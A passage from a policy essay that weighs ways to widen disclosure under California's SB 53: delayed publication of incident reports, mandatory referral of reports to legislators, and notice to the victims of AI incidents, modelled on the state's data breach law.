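Delayed disclosure would suit reports that are dangerous only for a time. The law could, for example, make a report public 90 days after the developer fixed the flaw, and no later than a year after filing. A report filed on 1 March 2027 about a flaw fixed on 1 June would become public on 30 August. If the developer never fixed the flaw, the report would become public on 1 March 2028 unless Cal OES showed that releasing it was still dangerous. Without the one-year limit, a developer could keep its report secret by leaving the flaw in place. Officials would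 still have to remove trade secrets and weapon-making instructions before releasing a report.

Mandatory referral would change one word in SB 53, so that Cal OES "shall" rather than "may" send incident reports to certain legislators. Legislators could then compare what a company told the state with what it told the public, which ordinary people can't do. They could also question Cal OES about particular cases in closed session. But the public would have to trust legislators to pursue what they found, and a legislator from the governor's party might be reluctant to embarrass the governor's office.

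Among the proposals for more disclosure, notifying the people harmed comes closest to having a prominent supporter, because Hugging Face's chief executive wants mandatory disclosure of hacks. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the authorities but not to the victims. California already has a model in its data breach law, section 1798.82 of the Civil Code, which requires companies to notify residents if an intruder takes their unencrypted personal information. If a breach affects more than 500 residents, the company must also send a sample notice to the attorney general, whose office publishes such notices online.

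A similar rule for AI incidents could require the developer to tell the victim which model was involved, when the incident happened and what the victim should do to stay safe. In the warehouse example, the injured worker would learn about the developer's role in time to sue. Developers would probably resist the rule for that reason. The notice wouldn't need to include technical details that could help an attacker, so the security argument against it is weak. A developer that didn't know whom its model had harmed could notify Cal OES, which could then help find the victims.
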